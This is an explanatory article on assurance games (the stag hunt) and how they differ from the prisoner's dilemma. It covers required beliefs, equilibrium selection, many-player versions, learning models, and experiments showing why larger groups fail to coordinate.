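# Assurance games and why large groups fail to coordinate on a shared benefit

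## What is an assurance game, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

In an assurance game, everyone does best if all take part in a joint effort, but anyone who doubts that the others will take part does better to play safe. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. They use it to explain failures that benefit nobody, such as a shared meadow that the neighbours never drain or an arms build-up that neither country wanted. People often confuse it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters because a remedy for one can fail to solve the other.

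The stag hunt comes from the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined how early humans might have begun to rely on one another. When a group hunted a deer, each man understood that he had to keep his post. But if a hare ran past within reach, he chased it "without scruple" and worried little about his companions losing their prey. Rousseau attributed this to short-sightedness, saying that such people gave no thought even to tomorrow. In the game theorists' version, the hunters can look ahead, and a hunter leaves only because he isn't sure the others will keep their posts.

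As the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the story leaves open what a hare is worth next to a share of the deer, and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. So suppose that each hunter receives 10 if all join the hunt, 0 for joining a hunt that fails, and 3 for playing safe and catching a hare, whatever the others do. Hunting the stag is the joint action and hunting the hare the safe action. With two hunters the payoffs look like this (the first number in each cell goes to the hunter whose choices label the rows):

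| | Other joins | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Joins** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Plays safe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has two in pure strategies, meaning that nobody chooses at random. In one, both hunters hunt stag, and either would drop from 10 to 3 by switching to hare. In the other, both hunt hare. This outcome is worse for both, but it is just as stable, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would drop from 3 to 0. The outcomes where only one hunts stag are not equilibria, since he would rather have a hare and his partner would rather have joined him.

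In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that the economist Martin Osborne (2004) gives in *Nash Equilibrium*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Informing gives each suspect a shorter sentence whether the other stays quiet (freedom instead of one year) or informs (three years instead of four). Both therefore inform and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed quiet.

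The two games have the same four outcomes but differ in how the players rank them. The usual labels for the payoffs are R for the reward when both cooperate, T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, P for the punishment when both defect, and S for the "sucker's" payoff from cooperating alone. In the hunt, joining counts as cooperating and playing safe counts as defecting.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
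|---|---|---|
| Ordering | R > T ≥ P > S | T > R > P > S |
| Example | 10 > 3 = 3 > 0 | 12 > 10 > 3 > 0 |
| Best reply to a cooperator | Cooperate | Defect |
| Best reply to a defector | Defect | Defect |
| Pure equilibria | Both cooperate; both defect | Both defect |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry is a little more permissive about the left-hand column. It also admits games in which P exceeds T, as when a second hare hunter is a help to the first.)

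The example in the right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. It changes only one number in the running example, so that a hunter who abandons his partner now gets 12 instead of 3. If each player had a perfectly reliable guarantee that the other would cooperate, both would cooperate in the assurance game, because 10 is better than 3, but defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because 12 is better than 10. Information can remove the doubt about the other player that prevents cooperation in the assurance game, but it can't remove the gain from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, which remains until somebody changes the payoffs or the players meet again.

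It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two games people are playing. Osborne models an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma if each country would most like to have bombs while its rival has none. But bombs are expensive, and a country may prefer not to build them as long as its rival doesn't either. The game is then a variant of the stag hunt, which he calls a model of the "security dilemma". Two countries that both arm could be playing either game. To tell which, an observer would have to know what each country would do if it felt sure the other wouldn't arm. The same ambiguity applies to the race between AI developers.

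Amartya Sen drew the distinction for groups of any size in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save and how heavily it should discount the future. Hammond (2008) restates the two cases in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In Sen's isolation paradox, which is the prisoner's dilemma with many players, everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, yet each person does better by defecting whatever the rest do. In the assurance problem, everyone still prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, but each person does better by defecting only if someone else defects. If all the others cooperate, cooperating is best. A person in the isolation paradox would therefore prefer to spend even when everyone else saves, so an agreement to save needs enforcement. A person in the assurance problem would keep the agreement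 willingly, given enough confidence that the rest will too. Karbowski (2016), in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, gives climate negotiations as an example of the isolation paradox, on the view that each state hopes to avoid cutting emissions while the rest cut theirs.

The two games therefore differ in what a player prefers when all the others cooperate. Hammond suggests that a utilitarian should want to turn isolation paradoxes into assurance problems, for instance by relying on the satisfaction people take in doing their part, or on the standing a rule gains when people follow it. But he notes that in a large population, one person's defection barely changes the share who comply, so defecting may still be the better choice unless the payoff to compliance jumps when everyone complies.

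### How much trust the better outcome needs

When a game has two equilibria, we cannot tell from the definition of equilibrium alone which one to expect. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing them. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. In the hunt, joint hunting is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 10 rather than 3. The other comparison, risk dominance, accounts for what a player stands to lose by being wrong about what the other will do.

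To see how it works, let p be the probability one hunter assigns to the other joining. Joining then pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is 10p on average. Playing safe pays 3 for certain. Joining is worthwhile when 10p is at least 3, so when p is at least 3/10. This is the required belief, the lowest probability of success at which the joint action makes sense. (The calculation treats the payoffs as already reflecting how the hunter feels about taking risks.) For any two-player assurance game in which both players face the same payoffs, the required belief is

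(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

A player who joins when the other stays out loses P − S, and one who stays out when the other joins forgoes R − T. Joining is worthwhile only if a player is confident enough that the other will join too. The confidence required rises with P − S and falls with R − T.

In a two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is best under the wider range of beliefs about what the other player will do. In the running example, joining is best when p is above 0.3 and playing safe is best when p is below 0.3. Joint hunting is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, which makes coordination fairly easy for two hunters with these payoffs.

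Suppose the hare is worth 6 instead of 3. The stag is still worth 10, so joint hunting remains payoff-dominant. But the required belief rises to 0.6, so safety is the better choice over more than half the range of beliefs, which makes it risk-dominant. This happens whenever the hare is worth more than 5, half the value of the stag. In Skyrms's example, the stag is worth 4 and the hare 3, so the required belief is 3/4. In Osborne's security dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the order of the table, the required belief is exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

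A quicker test gives the same answer. Safety is risk-dominant when T + P is greater than R + S, meaning that safety has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the name "stag hunt dilemma" for games that meet this condition. The entry calls it only a "putative" principle that a rational player with no information should treat the two choices as equally likely. A more cautious rule, maximin, has the player choose the option with the best worst case. Under this rule, the player chooses the hare in every stag hunt, however valuable the stag. That seems too cautious, because maximin suits contests in which the opponent wants you to do badly, and a fellow hunter doesn't. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but by 1995 Harsanyi had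 come to favour risk dominance.

The required belief is about what the other players will do, and doubt about this is called strategic uncertainty. It can exist even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. Each hunter knows exactly what a stag is worth but not what the other will do. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, described the subjects of one series of experiments as "uncertain only about each other's strategy choices". Strategic uncertainty differs from doubt about a coin or the weather because the other hunter is also trying to work out what you will do. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, measured it with a method from research on lotteries, finding the sure payment that a person values as much as playing the game. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues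 (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, did this with a stag hunt and other games. They varied only the source of the uncertainty, to separate people's attitudes to strategic uncertainty from their attitudes to ordinary risk.

Skyrms thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma and too little to the stag hunt, partly because the first can turn into the second. Take a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round, the same pair plays again with probability 0.6. Suppose each player can either always defect or follow a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. Two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the strategies meet, the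 constant defector expects 7 and the trigger player expects 4. Since 7.5 is more than 7 and 5 is more than 4, it is an equilibrium for both players to use trigger and also for both to always defect, so the repeated game is an assurance game. The required belief is 2/3, meaning that trigger is the better choice if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to use it. Future rounds remove the gain from defecting against a trigger player, but each player still has to trust the other to cooperate. If the chance of another round is below one half, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

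Skyrms also took the stag hunt as a model of the social contract. Life without the contract must be an equilibrium, or it would be easy to leave, and life under the contract must be one too, or it would not last. Reform means moving from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium when whoever moves first bears the risk. Skyrms found standard theory discouraging. It explains little about how hare hunters would come to change their beliefs about one another, and in models of slow cultural evolution with random pairing, a population tends to end up hunting hare. His more hopeful results came from models in which individuals learn whom to hunt with.

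### Three games for larger groups

Rousseau's hunters were a group, as are the parties to most social contracts. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but that it is "difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people to agree to do so. With more than two players, one has to specify how many must join and what happens when some do not.

In the strictest form of an assurance game, everyone must join for anyone to get the shared benefit. Osborne defines the stag hunt this way for any number of hunters. If one goes after a hare, the stag escapes and everyone who stayed at their post gets nothing. The payoffs of 10, 0 and 3 stay the same, as do the two pure equilibria. There are no others because when only some hunters join, each one who joined gets 0 and would switch to a hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake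 that a single polluter would spoil.

Many joint efforts can succeed even if a few people stay away. In the threshold form, the hunt succeeds if at least a given number or share of the players, called the participation threshold, join. Anyone who joins gets 10 if the group reaches the threshold and 0 if it falls short, and anyone who plays safe gets 3 either way. As long as the threshold is at least two, everyone joining and everyone playing safe are again the only pure equilibria. This depends on the stag going only to those who hunted it. If people who stayed away also received a share, each would hope that others would make up the numbers, and some of the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma would return. In smoother versions, each additional participant helps a little. According to the Stanford entry, Bovens suggested that such a game is a many-person stag hunt when a player does better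 by defecting if most others defect and by cooperating if most others cooperate.

The third form replaces the choice between joining and staying out with a choice of how hard to work. In the minimum-effort game, also known as the weakest-link game, each player picks an effort level and receives

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort), with a greater than b and b greater than zero.

The experiments in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) made it a standard tool. Suppose efforts run from 1 to 7, with a equal to 2 and b equal to 1. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 7. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns minus 5. Every level of effort is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a player who goes higher alone loses b per unit without raising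 the minimum, while one who goes lower saves b per unit but loses a. The game therefore has seven pure equilibria instead of two, each better for everyone than the one below it, and a group can get stuck at any of them.

With only two effort levels, this is the all-must-join game again, with the same kind of required belief. An extra unit of effort always subtracts b from a player's payoff and adds a only if everyone else also chooses the higher level. The higher level is therefore worth choosing when the player believes the probability of everyone else choosing it is at least b/a, or one half with these numbers. In a pair, this belief is about one other person, but in a larger group it is about all the others.

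## Why does adding players make the better outcome harder to reach?

Adding players doesn't change the equilibria. In the stag hunt, everyone joining the hunt and everyone playing it safe are both equilibria, whether there are two hunters or a hundred. Goeree and Holt (2005) make the same point about the minimum-effort game in *An experimental study of costly coordination*.

In a larger group, a player needs more trust in each of the others to risk cooperating. Size can also hurt in another way, because in some repeated games a larger group makes defecting so profitable that cooperation stops being an equilibrium. To separate the two effects, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoffs are the same for every group size when all cooperate, when all defect, and when one player acts differently from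 all the others. In one version, a player who is sure that everyone else will use the trigger strategy should use it too if the chance of another round is above 1/2, however large the group. But if the player thinks each of the others is equally likely to use trigger or to always defect, trigger is the better choice only when the chance of another round is at least 2/3 in a pair, 8/9 in a group of four and 0.996 in a group of nine.

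### How sure each player must be of every other

When the hunt needs everyone, the required belief is still 0.3, but it is now the probability that all n − 1 others join. Suppose a hunter thinks that each of them will join with probability q, and that their choices are independent, so that one person's choice carries no information about another's. All of them join with probability q multiplied by itself n − 1 times, and joining is worthwhile when

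10 × qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 3, or q ≥ 0.3^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that each companion turns up, q, must be at least 0.30 with two hunters, 0.67 with four, 0.87 with ten, and 0.99 with a hundred. A hunter who is 90% sure of each companion should join a party of 12 but not a party of 13, because the chance that all the others turn up falls from 31% to 28%, below the required 30%. This is true even though the thirteenth hunter is as reliable as the rest and the stag is worth as much as before.

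The same calculation applies to each step up in the minimum-effort game, where a player had to see a one-half chance that all the others would also step up. In a pair, the player must give the other player a 0.50 chance of stepping up, but in a group of 15 the player must give each of the other 14 a 0.95 chance.

These numbers are tipping points, not predictions of how often hunters will join. If every hunter joined with exactly the required probability, each would be indifferent between stag and hare, so this is a third equilibrium, in which everyone chooses at random. Treating it as a prediction would imply that people join more often in larger groups. Goeree and Holt mention a similar oddity in the minimum-effort game, where a higher cost of effort makes high effort more common in the equilibria with random choice.

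Better payoffs can make up for extra players, up to a point. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, calculated this trade-off for a repeated game in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. Each player earns $20 a round if all cooperate and $11 if all defect, and cooperating costs X. After each round, the game continues with probability 3/4. A player who tries to cooperate gives up X for certain in the first round and, if all the others are trying too, gains $9 in each of an expected three further rounds. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that all the others are trying is at least X/27. When X is $9, a player in a pair must be 33% sure that the other will cooperate, while a player in a group of four must be 69% sure of each of the others. Cutting X to $1 lowers the requirement for a group of four to 33%, but in a group of ten it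 is 69% again.

However, the required payoff soon becomes absurdly large. If a hunter is 90% sure that each companion will take part, a stag worth 8 justifies joining a party of ten. In a party of a hundred, the stag would need to be worth about 100,000.

### Choosing between the equilibria

Knowing what a hunter would have to believe doesn't tell us what he will believe. Theorists have tried to fill this gap by extending risk dominance to larger groups. One extension uses a potential, a concept that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed in general form in 1996. A potential assigns one number to every possible set of choices, and when a single player switches, that number changes by exactly as much as the player's own payoff. This extension predicts that the group will end up at the equilibrium with the highest potential.

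In the running example, we can find the potential by starting with everyone playing safe and moving the hunters over to the stag one at a time. The first gives up a hare and gets nothing, so he loses 3. So does every later one except the last, who completes the party and goes from 3 to 10, a gain of 7. The total change is

7 − 3(n − 1) = 10 − 3n.

Joint hunting has the higher potential only if the payoff from a successful hunt, 10, is greater than n times the safe payoff, 3. This holds for two or three hunters but not for four or more. For two hunters, the test gives the same answer as risk dominance. When we raised the value of the hare to 6, safety became risk-dominant, and 10 is less than 2 × 6.

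In the minimum-effort game, the potential is a times the lowest effort minus b times the sum of everyone's efforts. If all n players choose the same effort e, the potential is (a − nb)e. It is therefore greatest at the highest effort if a is greater than nb, and at the lowest effort if a is less than nb. When a is 2 and b is 1, a equals nb for two players and is less than nb for any larger group. The experiments of van Huyck and colleagues used groups of 14 to 16, far more than two, which is why Goeree and Holt call those parameters "rather extreme".

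Potential is one of several criteria for selecting an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games* (Kim, 1996) extended others to groups, and *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas. One of these criteria is Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. Another comes from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who supposed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. A third comes from Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob's model of evolution, in which players adopt whatever does best against the current population but occasionally make mistakes. In the running example, each criterion amounts to a different guess about how likely all the other hunters are to join.

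| Criterion | Chance that all the others join | Largest group that hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with rare mistakes | (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ | 2 |
| Highest potential; small errors about payoffs | 1/n | 3 |
| Risk dominance | 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ | 4 |

Under the evolutionary criterion, each of the other hunters independently has a 50% chance of joining. Under the criteria in the middle row, a hunter considers every possible number of companions, from none to all, equally likely. Under risk dominance, each of the others has a 70% chance of joining, because joining is the better choice for 70% of the possible beliefs about whether the hunt will succeed.

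The criteria differ on the group size at which hunters switch to playing safe, but under all of them a group of five or more plays safe. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because hunters need not believe any of the three guesses. The potential also counts only what players gain or lose by their own switches and ignores the effects on everyone else, which matter a great deal to the players. Suppose each of two hunters received an extra 8 whenever the other played safe. Both would then prefer playing safe together, which would give them 11 each, to hunting together, which would still give them 10 each. But neither controls his own bonus, so the gain or loss from switching is unchanged and the potential still favours the hunt. Before treating the outcome with the highest potential as a forecast, we need to explain how players would reach it.

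### Mistakes and learning

Group size matters when people make mistakes, because the risk of trusting others then depends on how many of them could make one. If players always gave the best reply to what they saw in the previous round, size would make no difference. In the minimum-effort game, for example, everyone would match the previous minimum and stay there.

Simon Anderson, Goeree and Holt modeled this in 2001. In their model, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and a noise parameter sets how often they err. If a player in the minimum-effort game works slightly harder, the extra effort always costs him b per unit, but it raises the minimum only if all the others are already working harder than he is. If each of them is above his level with probability one half, that happens half the time in a pair but only once in 512 times in a group of ten. Players in the larger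 group therefore choose low effort more often, which further lowers the expected payoff from high effort for the rest.

Anderson and his co-authors proved that when effort can take any value in a range, the game has exactly one noisy equilibrium of this kind, and that effort in it falls as the group grows or as each unit of effort takes more from a player's payoff. This equilibrium maximises the expected potential plus a measure of how spread out the choices are, multiplied by the amount of noise. As the noise shrinks, the second term fades and the group approaches the equilibrium with the highest potential, which gives the potential a basis in behaviour that it otherwise lacks.

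The running example shows how errors can cause more errors. In the model, a hunter joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/μ)), where d is the expected gain from joining and μ is the noise. With μ set to 1, a hunter who is certain that the others will come expects to gain 7 and stays away about once in 1,100 times. In a party of ten, the chance that at least one of the nine others is missing is then just under 1%. This hardly changes the gain from joining, so the error rate settles at about one in a thousand.

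In a party of a hundred, the same error rate leaves a 9% chance that someone else is missing. The expected gain from joining drops to 6.1, so hunters stay away about once in 460 times. That lowers the chance that the other 99 all turn up to 81%, which makes joining less attractive again. The chance falls to 54% at the next step and to practically zero at the one after that. With this much noise, joint hunting can't last in a party of more than about 43. It can last in a party of ten, but so can everyone hunting hare, because the game with only two choices can have more than one noisy equilibrium. A party of ten that starts out hunting hare will keep doing so.

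Vincent Crawford's 1995 adaptive model relies less on mistakes than on differences in people's initial expectations. Suppose everyone in the minimum-effort game starts by choosing a number from 1 to 7 at random. The average choice is 4 in a group of any size, but the lowest choice averages 2.9 in a group of two and 1.1 in a group of 15. In Crawford's model, players see the minimum and move part of the way towards it, each by a somewhat different amount. In a large group, the next minimum again falls well below the average, which draws the group down further. As players gain experience, their differences shrink and the group settles.

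Where play settles depends on how it began. If everyone started with the same expectation, the minimum would equal the average and the drift would never begin, even in a very large group. On Crawford's account, size is harmful because players disagree, so something that made them agree at the start could protect a large group. Under the selection criteria, the equilibrium depends only on the payoffs and the number of players, so initial agreement makes no difference.

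### When size does no harm

The calculation that gave 0.99 for a hundred hunters assumed that they decide independently. But they might all watch the same sky and join only when it looks clear, in which case either everybody comes or nobody does. A hunter who thinks the others will join with probability 0.3 then faces a 0.3 chance of success whether there are two hunters or a hundred.

Vespa and colleagues calculated the required belief for the two extremes, independent and perfectly correlated choices. Their experiments ruled out perfect correlation, since cooperation fell when they enlarged the groups. But partial correlation helps a good deal. Suppose there is an even chance that the hunters all follow the same sign, and otherwise each decides alone. In either case, a given hunter joins with probability q. The probability that all the others join is then at least q/2 however many there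 are, so a belief of 0.6 about each is enough in a group of any size. A hunter may also be unsure how bold people in general are. If he thinks every joining rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that all the others join is 1/n. The potential rests on the same assumption. For ten hunters, the chance is 10%, compared with 0.2% if each of the others joined independently with probability one half.

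The earlier numbers also depend on the assumption that a single absence ruins the hunt. Suppose instead that the hunt succeeds if at least 70% of the group joins, and choices are again independent. If each player joins with probability 0.8, a group of ten succeeds with probability 0.88 and a group of a hundred with probability 0.99. If each joins with probability 0.6, the chance of success falls from 0.38 for a group of ten to about 0.025 for a group of a hundred. In a large group, the share who join is nearly always close to each player's probability of joining, so the group almost surely succeeds if that probability is above 70% and almost surely fails if it is below.

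The next table gives the lowest probability of joining that a hunter must assign to each of the others before it makes sense to join.

| Players | All must join, independent choices | 70% must join, independent choices | All must join, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

With a 70% threshold, the required probability still rises as the group grows, but it levels off near 0.70 instead of approaching 1. Group size is no obstacle when the hunt needs a fixed number of people. For example, if seven hunters are enough, a hundred villagers who each join with a probability of 0.1 will succeed 88% of the time.

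The potential leads to a similar conclusion. If we again switch the hunters to joint hunting one by one, each loses 3 until the party is one short of the threshold, and each gains 7 from then on. If 60% must join, the gains outweigh the losses, so joint hunting has the higher potential in a group of any size. If 80% must join, it has the higher potential only in groups smaller than ten. With these payoffs, the dividing line for large groups is a threshold of 70%, which is also the share of beliefs for which joining is the better choice in a pair. Much of the pessimism about large groups comes from using the extreme case, a unanimity rule, as the standard example.

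In the bank game that Arifovic and colleagues study, each depositor can withdraw or wait, and waiting is the better choice if a large enough share of depositors wait. If everyone waits, each receives 2. Those who withdraw early receive 1.54 in one version of the game and 1.33 in the other until the money runs out, and their withdrawals leave less for the rest. Waiting is the better choice if fewer than about 30% withdraw in the first version, or fewer than half in the second. Each selection criterion they consider gives the same answer for 10 depositors as for 100, so by these criteria a group of 10 is already large.

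Their simulations of learning give a different result. The simulated depositors compare what waiting and withdrawing would have earned them in past rounds, and about 30% of them withdraw at the start. In the riskier version, groups of ten end in a bank run 64% of the time and groups of a hundred 96% of the time. In the safer version, groups of ten end up waiting 96% of the time, and groups of a hundred always do. Larger groups are more predictable in both versions, but whether this helps or hurts them depends on which side of the threshold they start on.

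Arifovic and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each person has less influence in a larger group. One depositor in a group of ten is 10% of the total, enough to push a group that is close to the threshold over it. Someone might therefore accept a loss for a few rounds in the hope of setting an example, which hardly anyone would notice in a group of a hundred.

A large group may also do well if its fallback requires everyone to take part. In an ordinary stag hunt, the trouble is that a hunter can catch a hare alone. Suppose instead that hares paid 3 each only if everyone hunted them. If the hunters switched from hares to stags one at a time, the first would lose 3 by switching, the last would gain 10, and the rest would neither gain nor lose. The total gain is 7 in a group of any size, and to choose stag, a hunter never needs to be more than 50% sure that each of the others will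 do so. In an evolutionary model of such unanimity games, Kim found that the better equilibrium is always selected.

But Kim's result depends on how the model describes evolution. In 1998, H. Peyton Young gave an example of a four-player unanimity game in which evolution favours neither equilibrium, even though one is better for everyone. Maruta and Okada (2006), in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, worked out when this can happen. They studied groups of n people choosing between two policies, each of which needs the support of at least m members, where m is more than half of n. For some payoffs, both equilibria survive in the long run if m is greater than (n + 3)/2. When m is this large, opinion can be split so that no single switch changes the outcome. If four people must be unanimous and two favour each policy, no one can bring about either policy by changing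 sides, so no one has a reason to switch. Kim's model draws every group at random from one population, so all players face the same mix of opinion. In the models of Young and of Maruta and Okada, players can face a much wider range of situations, including such deadlocks.

All of these results assume that only those who take part receive the benefit. Jorge Pacheco, Skyrms and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009. In their model, a population keeps forming hunting parties, each of which needs a minimum number of contributors, and everyone in a successful party shares the catch whether or not they helped. In a very large population, contributors die out if the return on their effort is too low. If the return is high enough, they survive as long as there are enough of them to begin with, usually alongside some free riders. But if the population is so small that it forms a single party,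 contributors always do worse than free riders, because everyone gets the same share and only contributors put in the effort. Contributors then die out even at returns that would sustain them in a large population. So for a party of a given size, a larger population can make cooperation easier to sustain.

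## What happens when people play these games in small and large groups?

Since 1990, economists have tested these predictions by paying people, mostly students, to play the games in groups of two to ninety. Larger groups have usually done worse, sometimes much worse, though the difference can disappear when the payoffs are more favorable.

### The slide to the lowest effort

In 1990, van Huyck and colleagues ran the minimum-effort game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people, who could not talk to one another. In each of ten rounds, everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Their pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. The table gives the payoffs in cents, converted from the dollar amounts that Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reprint in *When and Why?*, a critical survey of coordination experiments.

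| Own choice | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | – | – |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | – |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

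Each player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents for each unit of the player's own number. The required belief is therefore one half, as in the earlier example with a equal to 2 and b equal to 1. Each player would earn $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 would earn only $0.10.

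After each round, participants learned only their own payoff. They could work out the group's lowest number from it, but not how many people had chosen that number. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups.

The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and people quickly moved up to 7. But when they restored the cost for five more rounds, high numbers became risky again and choices collapsed, even though participants had just seen that the group could reach 7.

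By contrast, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7 when the same two people played together throughout. People whose partner changed at random from round to round did not manage this, so having one person to worry about instead of fourteen doesn't fully explain the fixed pairs' success. In a fixed pair, a player who chooses a high number can hope his partner will see it and respond in the next round.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of four other studies that used variants of the same game. For each group size, its table shows the percentage of groups in which each number was the lowest chosen in the fifth round.

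| Group size | Groups | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the 24 groups of six or more was at the highest level, and 22 were at the lowest. Weber also ran five groups of 12 as a comparison for his study of growing groups, and none coordinated on anything above 1. Once groups this large reached the lowest level, they did not rise again.

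Coordination on high effort drops most when a third player is added. If the others choose independently, a player needs to be 50% sure that the other person will choose high effort in a pair, 71% sure of each of the others in a group of three, and 87% sure of each in a group of six. Observed coordination falls as this threshold rises. The criterion of highest potential predicts the results less well. With these payoffs, it predicts the lowest effort in any group larger than two, but by the fifth round only 37% of the groups of three were at the lowest effort, and 18% were at the highest.

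The table calls for some caution because it combines separate studies with different participants, and it contains only two groups of nine and none of four or five. But the pattern is clear enough that these gaps hardly matter for this game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, observed that strategic uncertainty seemed to drive the behaviour and that the usual refinements of equilibrium could not explain it. Those refinements discard equilibria that a player could leave without losing money. In this game, a player who is the only one to leave any of the seven equilibria loses money, so the refinements discard none of them.

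### Ten players against eighty

A group of 14 counts as large in this literature mainly because laboratories are small. Arifovic and colleagues avoided this limit by linking a laboratory in Amsterdam to one in Valencia. They recruited 1,246 people to play the bank game described above, in which waiting is the joint action and withdrawing is the safe one. Each person played 50 paid rounds in the same group, which had either 10 members or 78 to 90. The screen showed how many members had withdrawn in each earlier round, along with a forecast that either many or few would withdraw in the current one. Participants knew that the forecasts were random, but a group could still have used them as a shared signal.

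As before, waiting is no longer the better choice once about 30% of members withdraw under the riskier payoffs, or half under the safer ones. In every group, at least 80% of members acted the same way over the last ten rounds.

| | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier payoffs | 5 withdrew, 5 waited, 2 followed the forecasts | 8 withdrew |
| Safer payoffs | 6 waited | 4 waited |

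With the riskier payoffs, seven of the 20 groups avoided a permanent run, and all seven were small. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. With the safer payoffs, size had no visible effect, and even the groups of 80 or more almost always waited.

People in large groups did not start out much more cautious. With the safer payoffs, 15% of people in small groups and 23% of those in large groups withdrew in the first paid round. With the riskier payoffs, the figures were 23% and 31% when the first forecast was for few withdrawals, and 68% and 64% when it was for many. None of these differences was statistically significant. The small groups may still have had a slight advantage when the forecast was for few withdrawals, because 23% is below the 30% threshold and 31% is above it. But when the forecast was for many, both sizes started far above the threshold,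 yet three of the six small groups escaped a run and none of the four large groups did.

The difference between large and small groups appeared in the next round, when 18% of people in the large groups with the riskier payoffs switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10% in the small groups. After that, behavior in the large groups barely changed. More than 85% of their members withdrew in two consecutive rounds, compared with 41% in the small groups, where the number of withdrawals kept rising and falling.

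This is hard to reconcile with the theories of equilibrium selection, which already treat ten players as a large group. Their formulas depend on the payoffs from waiting and withdrawing at each possible share of withdrawals. With ten players, the shares already run from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and finer steps hardly change the calculation. With the safer payoffs, for instance, the criterion of highest potential favours waiting in groups of up to six and withdrawing in any larger group, so it doesn't distinguish between ten players and a hundred.

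Risk dominance and highest potential both favour withdrawing in every group, yet all the groups with the safer payoffs in the experiment waited. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model of evolution favours withdrawing with the riskier payoffs and waiting with the safer ones. This matches all 12 large groups, although the safer payoffs lie exactly on the model's dividing line between the two. But the model doesn't explain why seven of the 12 small groups with the riskier payoffs did something other than withdraw. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Arifovic and colleagues call the behaviour of small groups "uninformative" about that of large ones when the joint action is risky enough.

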